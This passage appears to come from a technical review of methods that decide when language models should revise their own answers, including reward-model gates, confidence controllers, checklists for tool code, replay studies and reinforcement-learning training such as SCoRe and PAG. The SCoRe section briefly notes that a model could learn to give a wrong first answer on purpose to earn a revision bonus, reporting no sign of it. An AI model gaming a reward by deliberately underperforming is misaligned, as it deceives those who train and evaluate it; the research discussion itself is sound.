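For hard problems, one prompt turns the step scores into written feedback on each solution, and another uses that feedback to revise the solution. The outcome reward model then keeps the best 40 of the 80 old and new solutions, and the gate repeats its checks. The loop ends when either check passes or after three rounds. Over five sets of mathematics questions, Llama-3-8B averaged 74.2 percent after one round and 75.6 percent after three, with no further gain from a fourth or fifth round. Majority voting over 120 answers averaged 70.8 percent.

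Chen and colleagues also replaced the gate with several alternatives. The figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B after at most one round, on the mathematics questions from MMLU and on 500 MATH problems:

| Which problems go to revision | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 44.0 |
| All | 60.9 | 38.8 |
| Those Llama labels hard | 65.2 | 45.0 |
| Those on which Llama states low confidence | 64.7 | 44.4 |
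| Those that fail the reward check | 66.4 | 43.6 |
| Those that fail the concentration check | 66.1 | 44.2 |
| Those that fail both checks | 67.3 | 46.0 |

Selective revision beat uniform revision by 6.4 points on MMLU and 7.2 on MATH. On MATH, it beat no revision by only 2 points, or ten problems. Using either check alone sent more problems to revision than using both, and on MATH neither check alone did noticeably better than no revision.

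Llama's own judgement was a poor substitute for the reward models. In a comparison with human difficulty ratings for MATH problems, every problem counted as easy when classed by Llama's stated confidence. Using that confidence as the gate therefore amounts to never revising, which is why its scores nearly match those in the first row. When Llama labelled problems as easy or hard, it identified only 10 percent of those that people had rated hard, compared with 68 percent for the reward-model gate.

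Another experiment gave the corrector feedback based on random step scores, while the gate still selected problems using the real scores. Accuracy fell from 67.3 to 66.4 percent on MMLU and from 46.0 to 43.8 percent on MATH. Real step scores in the feedback accounted for the whole gain over voting on MATH, but only about a third of it on MMLU. The rest of the MMLU gain presumably came from choosing the right problems and generating more solutions for them.

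### Reassessing difficulty and keeping good steps

*Not All Queries Need Deep Thought* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) extended this approach in a system called CoFiCot. It also starts with 40 solutions and uses the same two reward models. Its gate rates each problem as easy, medium or hard on three measures and averages the ratings. Two of the measures resemble MAgICoRe's checks, and the third is the model's own estimate of how many steps the problem needs. Easy problems go straight to a weighted vote, medium ones get up to two rounds of revision, and hard ones get up to three.

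In each round, the process reward model finds the first step in a solution that scores below 0.5. The corrector keeps the earlier steps, rewrites that one and regenerates everything after it. Tyen and colleagues used a similar procedure with known error locations, whereas here the reward model supplies the location. The "verified" steps are only those that the reward model scored well, so if it misses an early mistake, the correction builds on it.

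After each round, the outcome reward model keeps the best 40 solutions, and the gate rates the problem's difficulty again. The loop stops early if the problem now counts as easy. Only two of the measures can change as the solutions improve, because the step estimate depends only on the question.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate with Llama-3-8B, again in percent:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
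| Revise nothing | 89.1 | 41.2 |
| Revise everything | 88.5 | 45.1 |
| Gate on answer concentration only | 86.8 | 43.4 |
| Gate on estimated steps only | 87.2 | 44.6 |
| Gate on all three measures | 91.8 | 47.9 |

The first two rows fit the break-even condition. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on GSM8K, where most answers were already right, and raised it by 3.9 points on the harder MATH problems. The full gate beat both alternatives on both datasets.

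The gates based on one measure gave no evidence of selecting answers better than chance. On MATH they scored between revising nothing and revising everything, as a random gate would be expected to. On GSM8K they scored below both, so a gate can evidently do harm even when its measure seems sensible. The GSM8K result suggests that these gates picked answers that revision was especially likely to make worse.

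Revising every MATH problem helped in CoFiCot but lowered the score by 5.2 points in MAgICoRe, although both used the same answering model and reward models. This is probably because CoFiCot's corrector keeps the early steps, so it has fewer chances to ruin a good solution. CoFiCot also had more room to improve, since voting without revision scored 41.2 percent in its test and 44.0 percent in MAgICoRe's.

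This may also explain why revising too much hurt CoFiCot less. A version that classed a problem as hard if any one of the three measures indicated it was hard scored 91.4 percent on GSM8K and 47.2 percent on MATH, nearly as good as averaging the measures.

CoFiCot's main results leave out MAgICoRe, which has a simpler gate but scored slightly higher on the same five datasets. CoFiCot's average accuracy was 75.0 percent with Llama-3-8B and 80.5 percent with GPT-3.5, while MAgICoRe's was 75.6 and 80.9 percent after three rounds.

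### Confidence while the answer is being written

CoRefine, from February 2026, uses a small controller network with about 211,000 parameters to decide whether to halt, recheck or try another approach. The controller needs only one answer at a time, and its input is 16 confidence values rather than the answer's text. Each value is an average over one stretch of the answer and reflects how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few candidate tokens over the rest. The loop can run for up to 20 rounds.

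Jin and colleagues trained a separate controller for each answering model, using 12,060 answers from DeepSeek-8B and 8,354 from Qwen3-32B. They labeled right answers "halt". They labeled each wrong answer with the action that later led to a right answer, if the records contained one. Otherwise, they used hand-written rules to choose a label from the shape of the confidence curve.

The controllers chose the labelled action about 84 percent of the time on validation data. The published precision and recall imply that DeepSeek's controller would have halted on about 37 percent of wrong answers (m) and continued on about 3.5 percent of right ones (f). For Qwen's controller, both rates were about 15 percent.

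Jin and colleagues say the controller never halts on a wrong answer, but they base this on three example problems. They also report 92.6 percent precision, but this is for CoRefine Tree, a variant that explores several answers in parallel, and covers only the 94 of 120 problems on which at least half the decisions were to halt. On the hardest contest, precision was 80 percent. The training data came from 30 percent of the problems in the same contests, so it probably included some of the 120 problems.

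The main tests used four mathematics contests with 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. These are the results for DeepSeek-8B, averaged over five runs:

| Contest | One answer (%) | Majority of 20 answers (%) | CoRefine (%) | Tokens saved against 20 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 79.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 77.4 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 77.3 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 77.5 |
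| HMMT 2025 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 58.0 |

With Qwen3-32B, CoRefine saved 62 to 95 percent of the tokens. The paper's headline figure of a 190-fold reduction compared with voting over 512 answers comes from dividing 512 by CoRefine's average of 2.7 attempts, while the measured token reductions ranged from 62-fold to 286-fold. Time savings were smaller because each revision has to wait for the previous one. In two of the four contests, CoRefine with Qwen took over a third longer than generating 20 answers in parallel.

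None of these results shows how much the gate contributes, because Jin and colleagues did not remove the controller or randomise its decisions. In the closest test, they replaced hand-written rules with a neural controller that also used text features. Accuracy rose from 83.7 to 86.3 percent on AIME 2024 and did not change on the other three contests.

During development, Jin and colleagues found that the model's confidence was much higher on first attempts than on later ones. A controller trained on all rounds together therefore treated every first attempt as unusually confident and halted immediately. This problem is relevant to any gate inside a loop. They corrected for it by comparing each attempt's confidence with the average for its round.

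One of the corrected controllers used only 1.3 to 1.6 attempts per problem, compared with 2.4 to 5.0 for the standard controller. It averaged 75.8 percent across the four contests, while the standard controller averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of three problems in 120. Another corrected controller averaged 69.2 percent, so the correction did not reliably improve accuracy. But the first controller's result suggests that many of the standard controller's extra rounds were unnecessary.

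### A checklist for code that runs once

An agent that books hotels or moves money may not be able to undo a failed attempt. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks the code of tool-calling programs before it runs. Many faults in these programs raise no error message. In one example, a program is meant to exclude hotels with a pool, but it uses an option that the booking tool doesn't support. The program would run without an error, so a gate that relies on error messages would accept it.

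RubricRefine first has the model write a checklist from the task and the tools' documentation. The checklist covers whether the program uses the right tools, calls them correctly, passes real data between them and returns the right kind of result. It stays fixed for the whole task. In each round, the model marks every item as pass or fail, suggests changes and scores the program from 1 to 10. The prompt caps the score at 4 if a required call is missing and at 7 if any other critical item fails.

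The loop stops when a version scores 10, after two consecutive rounds without a new best score, or after five rounds. The system then runs the best-scoring version, which may not be the last one. The loop stopped within two rounds on about 90 percent of tasks, and nearly all the improvement came from the first revision.

RubricRefine solved an average of 86 percent of the tasks in M3ToolEval, a test of programs that combine several tools, across seven models, compared with 62 percent for a single attempt and 64 percent for Self-Refine, which uses free-form criticism. Self-Debug, which can run the code, solved 74 percent. It revises only when the program raises an error, so it misses faults that don't raise one.

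LeVine and colleagues also ran the loop with a generic checklist, and it solved 78 percent. Generating five programs and choosing one with a task-specific checklist solved 69 percent, so the checklist worked better for guiding revision than for picking a program. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the checklist supplies both the stopping score and the feedback. A test of the gate alone would keep the feedback the same and change only the stopping rule.

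Programs that received the top score of 10 usually worked. With Gemma-4-26B, the smallest model, 87 percent of them were correct. Gemma's middle scores were much less reliable, but this did little harm because only programs that score 10 are accepted.

The gate also depends heavily on the tool documentation. When LeVine and colleagues shortened the tool descriptions, GPT-4o did worse both with and without RubricRefine, but it still scored about 20 points higher with RubricRefine. When they replaced the names of the tools' inputs with wrong ones, RubricRefine scored 42 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single attempt. The checklist included the wrong names as requirements, so the evaluator rejected correct calls and the corrector rewrote them. On API-Bank, where most tasks need only one tool call, there were few of the faults the checklist targets, and RubricRefine made little difference.

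### What each gate costs and saves

| System | What the gate observes | Cost of the gate | Revision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | The text of one solution | A trained model reads every solution | 52 to 73 percent of Llama 70B's GSM8K answers skip revision |
| MAgICoRe | Reward scores and agreement | 40 solutions, each scored by two reward models | About 62 percent of problems skip revision |
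| CoFiCot | The same, plus an estimate of the steps needed | As for MAgICoRe, plus one short prompt | About 40 to 60 percent of problems skip revision |
| CoRefine | Confidence at each token | Under a millisecond per decision | 40 to 60 percent of problems end within two attempts |
| RubricRefine | Code, checked against a task-specific list | One call to write the list and one per round to score | About 90 percent of tasks end within two of five rounds |

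The percentages are not directly comparable because the systems use very different amounts of computation before any revision. MAgICoRe and CoFiCot must generate 40 solutions before their gates can decide whether to revise, even for a trivial question. They use less computation than revising all 40 solutions would, but more than answering once. CoRefine's gate uses almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

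The gates also prevent different kinds of wasted rounds. ART's Asker skips revision for solutions that look complete, but it can't predict whether a revision will return the same answer. MAgICoRe and CoFiCot stop once their solutions agree well enough, which avoids unnecessary rounds but also ends the search if the solutions agree on a wrong answer. RubricRefine's patience rule limits the rounds spent on programs that never reach the top score, which would use up every round if the loop ran until acceptance.

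### Gains from a better-trained evaluator

Comparing one of these systems with ordinary self-correction tests two changes at once, the addition of a gate and the use of an evaluator with its own knowledge or training. ART's Asker learned from thousands of worked GSM8K solutions. When Shridhar and colleagues built it from MetaMath, a 13-billion-parameter model with much more mathematical training, and kept the same corrector, Llama 70B's accuracy rose from 62.7 to 64.1 percent and the share of answers sent for revision fell from 36 to 27 percent. Better training therefore made the gate more accurate. About 40 percent of the first answers were wrong, so a gate that flagged 27 percent must still have missed at least about a third of the wrong ones.

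The same training data can also improve the answering model directly. Fine-tuning Llama 70B on GSM8K gave 63.2 percent, close to the 63.9 percent that ART reached with its original 13-billion-parameter Asker and Truster. But training a 13-billion-parameter model for ART took only 4 GPU-hours, compared with 75 for fine-tuning Llama 70B.

In MAgICoRe, the reward models help even without revision. On MATH, weighting the votes by reward scored 44.0 percent, compared with 40.6 for an ordinary majority vote over 120 answers. Selective revision then raised the score to 46.0, so more than half of the total gain came from the weighting. On MMLU, the weighting added 1.7 points and selective revision added 2.6.

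The contrast is larger in CoFiCot. Adding the gate raised its MATH score by 2.8 points over revising everything, while switching to a stronger process reward model raised it by 6.6 points, from 48.3 to 54.9 percent. A stronger outcome reward model added 2.9 points. Better reward models improve the feedback and the choice of solutions as well as the gate, so a developer with a weak reward model would probably gain more by replacing it than by refining the rules for when to revise.

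RubricRefine needs no training, and its evaluator is normally the answering model with a different prompt. To test whether an independent judge would do better, LeVine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score programs written by GPT-4.1. The success rate was 86.1 percent, compared with 85.2 percent when GPT-4.1 scored its own programs, a difference within the variation between runs. For this task, a detailed checklist seems to have mattered more than using a different model as the judge.

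## Replays of the same saved answers under different stopping rules

Adding a gate to a working system usually also changes the feedback, the evaluator and the number of answers, so it is hard to tell how much the gate contributes. To avoid this problem in a replay, researchers run the model once and save every first answer, revision and verdict. They then apply each stopping rule to the same records, so the rules differ only in which saved answer they return.

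### Recording once and deciding many times

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes the procedure for a loop between a writer model and a critic model. The loop runs to its maximum depth on every question, and each rule then picks a stopping round from the saved drafts. Because all the rules see the same drafts, none can score higher through luckier samples. The drafts also need to be generated only once.

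A gate has to beat two simple policies: keeping every first answer and revising every answer. The saved answers also show the highest score a gate could reach, which is the score of an oracle that picks a correct version whenever one exists.

A replay matches live use only if the stopping rule could not have changed the text it chooses from. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this condition for rules that cut off a chain of reasoning. An evaluator that sends its criticism to the corrector violates this condition, because a different evaluator would have led to a different revision. A rule must also use only the information available when it decides. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) compared a replay with live early stopping in looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times. For three rules on 600 questions, the stopping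 point, the answer and its correctness agreed in all 1,800 cases.

The compute counted for a stopping rule should include any calls to a model judge that the rule uses to decide when to stop, but not the calls researchers make to grade the final answers.

### Twenty-nine models on three tasks

Zhang compared keeping, revising and gating for 29 open models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. Five of the 87 model-dataset combinations are missing, which leaves 82 settings. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

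The gate uses only information available before the revision, including the length of the first answer, whether the scoring program could read it, and the average and lowest probabilities of its tokens. For yes-or-no questions, the gate also uses how much more probability the model gave one answer than the other. For arithmetic, it can use how the model's probability is spread over several candidate numbers.

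To train the gate, Zhang revised answers to questions with known solutions and recorded which revisions repaired an answer and which damaged one. Separate classifiers predict the two outcomes, using standard statistical models such as logistic regression and ensembles of small decision trees. The latest version of the training program chooses the gate's threshold using predictions on questions left out of each fit, then applies it unchanged to a separate evaluation set.

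The results vary widely, as these accuracy figures in percent show:

| Model and task | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |

Llama's gated answers score 26 points higher than its first answers, but nearly all of that gain comes from revision alone. In Zhang's counts, the gate allowed 369 of the 381 revisions that fixed a wrong answer and 24 of the 44 that spoiled a right one. If both sets of counts cover the same questions, the gate protected 20 right answers and blocked 12 fixes, a net gain of 8 questions out of 1,319.

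Qwen2.5-7B is the best case for gating. Revising every answer lowered its score by 8.5 points, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it by 5.2. With gating, Qwen3-Coder scored the same as it did with its first answers, so it presumably revised nothing.

Across the full results, the gate beat both baselines in 19 of the 25 BoolQ settings that have a gate score, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. It beat the better baseline by more than one point in nine of these 29 settings. On GSM8K there was often little to gain, because revising every answer changed accuracy by less than a point in 17 settings.

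Some of that stability comes from the revision procedure. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision. It used the KEEP-or-CHANGE prompt, and the system kept the old answer whenever the output didn't follow the format. The model chose KEEP 869 times, and the system defaulted to it another 432 times. The remaining 18 outputs didn't change the score. The unchanged score is therefore weak evidence of whether OLMo can correct its mistakes.

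Zhang also recorded which of the three policies an automatic selector chose for each setting. The chosen policy scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings, so choosing a policy for each model and task doesn't guarantee an improvement.

In another experiment, Zhang kept the first BoolQ answers of 11 models fixed and varied only the revision instruction. One instruction was neutral, two urged the model with increasing force to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, and fell least with the neutral one. Stronger pressure to switch made more additional correct answers wrong than it corrected additional wrong ones. A gate fitted to one instruction would therefore probably need refitting for another.

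Zhang rightly describes the gate results as exploratory. Not every saved result can be matched to the program and settings that produced it, and older versions of the training program set thresholds using whatever validation data they were given. Some gates may therefore have been tuned on the same questions used to grade them. In three settings, the gate is recorded as revising every answer, yet its score differs from the score for always revising. The two scores should be identical if they cover the same questions.

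Token limits are another problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 650 of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 1,319 first attempts reached the limit before the reasoning had finished. Llama-3.1-70B's starting score of 35 percent on the same problems also suggests that some answers were truncated or unreadable. A gate may do well in such cases by detecting incomplete answers, which is useful but doesn't require it to identify faulty reasoning.

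### Predicting an error and predicting a repair

A gate can detect mistakes accurately and still select answers that revision makes worse on average. Suppose one answer has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, but on this kind of question revision repairs only 5 percent of wrong answers and damages 20 percent of right ones. The expected change from revising it is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.2, a loss of 5 percentage points. Another answer has only a 30 percent chance of being wrong, but revision repairs half of such errors and damages 2 percent of right answers, for an expected gain of 13.6 points. A gate that ranks answers by their chance of being wrong would revise the first answer before the second.

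Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, measured how much this matters. Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions from memory and then revised its answers after reading five retrieved Wikipedia passages, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. The researchers trained two gates from the same model. Both read the question, the first answer and the passages, but one learned to predict whether the first answer was right and the other learned to predict the effect of revising it. They then applied both to the same saved answers to 25,870 questions. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs for the gates:

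| Retrieval method | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Gate predicts errors | Gate predicts the effect | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 47.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 56.7 |
| Keyword search | 47.4 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Keyword search with reranking | 47.4 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Predicting the effect of revision worked better than predicting errors with all three methods, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant across training runs only for dense retrieval. Predicting errors was therefore a reasonable substitute here. One likely reason is that revision repaired at least three times as many answers as it damaged, and revising an answer that stays wrong wastes computation but doesn't lower accuracy.

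The better gate still allowed 38 to 46 percent of the harmful revisions. Harmful revisions can be hard to foresee. In one case, the first answer correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, and the top passage confirmed it, but the corrector switched to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentioned.

Most of the gate's gain over revising everything depended on the passages. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues retrained the gate without them, that gain fell from between 1.1 and 1.3 points to about 0.2. A gate for intrinsic self-correction has no such passages to compare with the answer, so it may have much less information for deciding when to revise.

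*MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) tested a rule-based gate against random selection on saved answers to 1,986 questions about long conversations. The gate sends an answer for revision if the model declined to answer, the question asks for a list, or the answer is longer than 20 words. It scored 67.2 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 65.2 for random selection with the same expected number of revision calls.

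The gate therefore selected questions better than chance, but reviewing every question scored 67.1 on the same measure, and a model judge rated those answers 0.67 points higher than the gated ones. The gate's advantage was that it used 938 calls, compared with 2,046 for reviewing everything. Reviewing everything was also fairly safe in this system, because the corrector could leave an answer unchanged and could make only small replacements when it edited.

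### A corrector that reads the wrong question

Wu and colleagues tested their stopping rule with a corrector that mostly makes answers worse. The rule allows revision of an answer only while its probability of being correct is below the break-even point. To make the corrector harmful, they altered numbers or conditions in its copy of each problem. The evaluator and the final grading used the original problem.

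In one example problem, a charge applies every 10 minutes over 150 minutes. Qwen2.5-3B's first answer, 75 dollars, was right, but only four of the evaluator's eight votes accepted it. The corrector's copy of the problem had 17 minutes instead of 10, and its answer, 40 dollars, got six of the eight votes.

The researchers saved five rounds of revisions and votes for 500 GSM8K problems, then replayed several rules:

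| Rule | Final accuracy (%) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | 70.0 | 0 |
| Revise once | 24.6 | 1 |
| Revise five times | 11.6 | 5 |
| Stop when most votes accept | 69.0 | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least seven of eight votes accept | 56.2 | 1.92 |
| Calibrated stopping | 72.2 | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that calibrated stopping beat five fixed rounds by 60.6 points. Most of that gap reflects how much damage the corrector did, since keeping the first answer also beat five rounds, by 58.4 points. The remaining 2.2-point advantage has a 95 percent interval of −0.4 to +4.8, so it may be due to chance. This advantage also depended on how the researchers estimated the evaluator's error rates. Their main method inferred the rates from the pattern of votes, but when they used labelled answers instead, the same stopping rule scored 69.0 percent.

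A stricter evaluator can do more harm in such a loop. The seven-vote rule rejected more correct answers than the majority rule did and sent them to the destructive corrector, and accuracy was 12.8 points lower.

On the 200 unaltered problems, the simplest policy, five fixed rounds of revision, raised accuracy from 74.0 to 87.5 percent. Calibrated stopping, which is more elaborate, reached 84.5 percent, or six fewer correct answers.

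### Changing an answer only on a clear vote

Wu and colleagues also replayed their fallback rule for evaluators that perform near chance. The rule needs no estimates of error rates, and it replaces the best version so far only if a new version gets at least five more votes. An answer that starts with four or more votes can never be replaced, because a new version would need at least nine votes out of a possible eight.

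These are the results in all seven replay settings, in percent. "Stress" marks the settings in which the corrector received an altered problem:

| Setting | Keep the first answer | Five fixed rounds | Calibrated stopping | Vote-margin fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, stress | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
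| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, stress | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single tool calls | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

Llama was the evaluator that needed the fallback. Its judgments were near chance and the calibration got its error rates wrong, so the calibrated rule kept revising correct answers. Accuracy fell from 80.3 to 22.3 percent under that rule, but finished at 79.3 percent with the fallback.

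Returning the version with the most votes, without the required margin, scored 45 points below the fallback, because with such a weak evaluator the highest count is largely luck. Wu and colleagues calculate that, even with this evaluator, a wrong revision has only about a 0.6 percent chance per round of replacing a right answer under the fallback. The fallback protects right answers by changing very few answers, which is also why it scored 6.5 points below five fixed rounds in the favourable setting.

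The calibrated rule and the fallback each beat the better of the two simple policies, always running five rounds or always keeping the first answer, in only one of the seven settings, the Qwen2.5-3B stress test. But a developer may not know in advance which simple policy is better. Choosing five rounds could lose up to 80 points, and keeping the first answer could lose up to 13.5. The fallback was never more than 6.5 points behind the better policy, so it is most useful as protection against a bad corrector.

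These fallback results are somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues tried margins from zero to eight votes on the same seven settings and selected five as the most robust. The fallback also saves little computation because it is an acceptance rule.

### The same boxes, scored differently

*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) shows that a scoring rule can reverse a conclusion. An earlier version of the study reported that revision improved a model's ability to locate objects in images. When Tripathy and Krishnan applied realistic stopping rules to the same saved outputs, the improvement disappeared.

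The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives a description such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left" and predicts a box around the object. The system draws the box on the image and asks the model to correct it, twice. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Tripathy and Krishnan trained the model on worked corrections, then trained a second version further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. They tested both on 505 images:

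| Rule for choosing the box | Trained on corrections (%) | With reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Last box | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Stop at 50 percent confidence | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| Stop at 90 percent confidence | 66.7 | 74.7 |
| Return the box with the highest confidence | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Oracle: return the box closest to the correct one | 82.0 | 82.0 |

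The original model also scored 79.6 percent with a single boxed answer. The earlier report had compared that score with the oracle's 82.0 percent, but no deployed system could obtain that 2.4-point gain. Every confidence rule did worse than returning the first boxed answer.

To measure confidence, the researchers showed the model each box and asked whether it was correct. The model's confidence correlated with box quality at only about 0.22. Average confidence was about 40 percent even though most boxes were right, so a 50 percent threshold sent many good boxes back for revision, and a 90 percent threshold sent back even more.

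Reinforcement learning reduced the damage from revising, mainly by teaching the model to change its boxed answer less. Stopping at the first boxed answer was still better, but the last one then scored only 5.5 points lower, instead of 15.6.

Tripathy and Krishnan attribute the failure to verification, meaning that the model couldn't identify the best of its boxes. Verification was clearly poor, but their results suggest that the corrector was at least as large a problem. Always selecting the best box would have gained only 2.4 points, or about 12 images. In a separate test, they drew the correct box on the image before asking for a revision, and the model barely used it. The average overlap with the right answer rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. They tested one small model with two rounds of revision, so stronger models could behave differently.

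### Stopping with a reliable score

Deciding when to stop is much easier when the system can measure the quality of each version. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), three models tried to make programs run faster and use less memory. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and one that passed scored up to 1, depending on its efficiency. The system kept the best version so far, so a bad revision could waste money but not lower the score.

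The remaining question is whether another round is worth its price. If x is the score, β the value of a full point of score, and c the cost of a round, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

βx − c × rounds

One more round is worthwhile when β times the expected improvement exceeds c. Hammar and colleagues estimated the expected improvement from 50 tasks and found that it shrank as the score rose. They proved that, under those conditions, the same cut-off is optimal in every round. The saved score never falls, so once it reaches the cut-off, no later round is worth its cost.

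On 50 other tasks, the cut-off had a higher average net value than every fixed number of rounds from one to six, in all 12 combinations of the three models and four values of β. The best fixed number depended on β, while the cut-off could use more rounds for programs that started badly. The result is about efficiency, because extra rounds in this system could never reduce quality.

Checks that run the code can also make a usually harmful corrector useful. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) studied small models that write and repair code. When a Llama model had to revise every program written by a Qwen model, it broke more programs than it fixed in each of three rounds, with net losses of 6, 7 and 22. When an execution check decided when to stop, the number of solved problems rose with each additional round. These figures come from single runs, but they match what the probability model predicts for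 a harmful corrector with a good gate.

*MMG2Skill* (2026) replayed, with and without early stopping, recorded attempts by AI agents. A model analysed each attempt and stopped the series when it judged that the agent had succeeded. On games, early stopping scored 66.1 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for running all five attempts. On tasks that use a graphical interface, both policies scored 55.7 percent, but early stopping needed fewer attempts. The study recommends against using this evaluator for poker, where the cards that determine the outcome may stay hidden and leave the evaluator without enough evidence to judge the result.

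### Limits of saved records

Wu and colleagues' stress tests produced large losses by deliberately giving the corrector a false version of the problem. A system in which one model summarises a task for another could introduce similar errors by accident, but the study doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

Another test changed the corrector partway through. A 256-token limit left some first answers unfinished, and only 45 percent of first answers were right. Two rounds of revision raised accuracy to about 87 percent. From the third round on, the corrector received altered problems, and by the sixth accuracy had fallen to 12 percent. Calibrated stopping reached 69.3 percent, far below the peak, because it used repair and damage rates from the first round and looked only one round ahead. A rule fitted to old records cannot detect that the rates have changed, so a developer would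 need to check for this separately.

Replays are also limited to the revision procedure that produced the saved answers. They can rank ways of choosing between those answers but can't show that revising was the best use of the extra call. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also had the model write a fresh answer from the same passages without seeing the first draft. A gate choosing between the draft and the fresh answer scored about two points higher than one choosing between the draft and its revision. Adding the revision as a third option gave no significant improvement. For Llama, the fresh answers were less accurate on average than the revisions, but they were more often right when the draft was wrong.

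*SVR* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and judge its own solutions. This training can change both the drafts and the decisions, so testing the method also requires new answers rather than saved ones.

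## Models trained to check and revise their own answers

Most of the systems described so far add a gate around an unchanged answering model. A developer can instead train the model itself to answer, judge and revise. The usual method is reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, where a program scores each attempt. The trained model revises without access to the known answers, so its revisions still count as intrinsic self-correction.

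### Why a second attempt comes to repeat the first

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve a MATH problem, read a note that its solution might contain an error, and solve the problem again. Their method, SCoRe, has no gate, so the model always makes the second attempt. Before training, that attempt lowered accuracy on 500 test problems from 52.6 to 41.4 percent.

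A model fine-tuned on examples of its own successful corrections still changed right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 55.4 percent on the first attempt to 41.2 percent on the second. Another version was trained on wrong solutions paired with right ones, along with examples in which a right solution stays right. It scored 55.0 percent on both attempts because it neither corrected any wrong answers nor changed any right answers to wrong ones. One problem was that the training examples were fixed. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the mistakes in those examples but worse at correcting its own.

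Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own current mistakes, but on the training problems, writing the best possible first answer and repeating it earns the same reward as improving a draft. In practice, the model drifts towards repeating. Once it seldom changes its answer, it produces few corrections for training to reward, so the habit is hard to undo.

SCoRe counters this collapse in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model then has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

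bonus = α(y₂ − y₁)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds 2 points to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and any other outcome adds nothing. If α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right answers, so the model could in principle learn to give a wrong first answer to collect the bonus. There is no sign that this happened, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0 percent with and without the bonus.

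After SCoRe training, the second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 percent, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. The share of wrong answers that the model corrected rose from about 10 to 14.5 percent, and the share of right answers that it spoiled fell from 30 to about 2 percent. Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point improvement in the effect of revision, so SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave its answer alone.

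A model trained to answer only once scored 61.8 percent. SCoRe scored 64.4 percent on its second attempt, a gain of 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but it made two attempts at each problem rather than one. Without the first stage of training, SCoRe's final score was 61.4 percent, and without the bonus it was 62.6 percent.

### Revising only after a negative verdict

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for "policy as generative verifier", puts a gate on revision inside the trained model. The model answers, writes a verdict on its answer, and tries again only if the verdict is negative. The text of the verdict is used both as evidence for the gate and as feedback for the revision.

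PAG's gate changes which answers the model practises revising. After training on MATH problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 62 percent of its first answers right, so if it had to revise all of them, copying the first answer would be correct 62 percent of the time. With the gate, about 82 percent of the answers that reach revision are wrong, based on the trained verifier's error rates, so copying would usually earn no reward. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer, it quickly stopped changing them.

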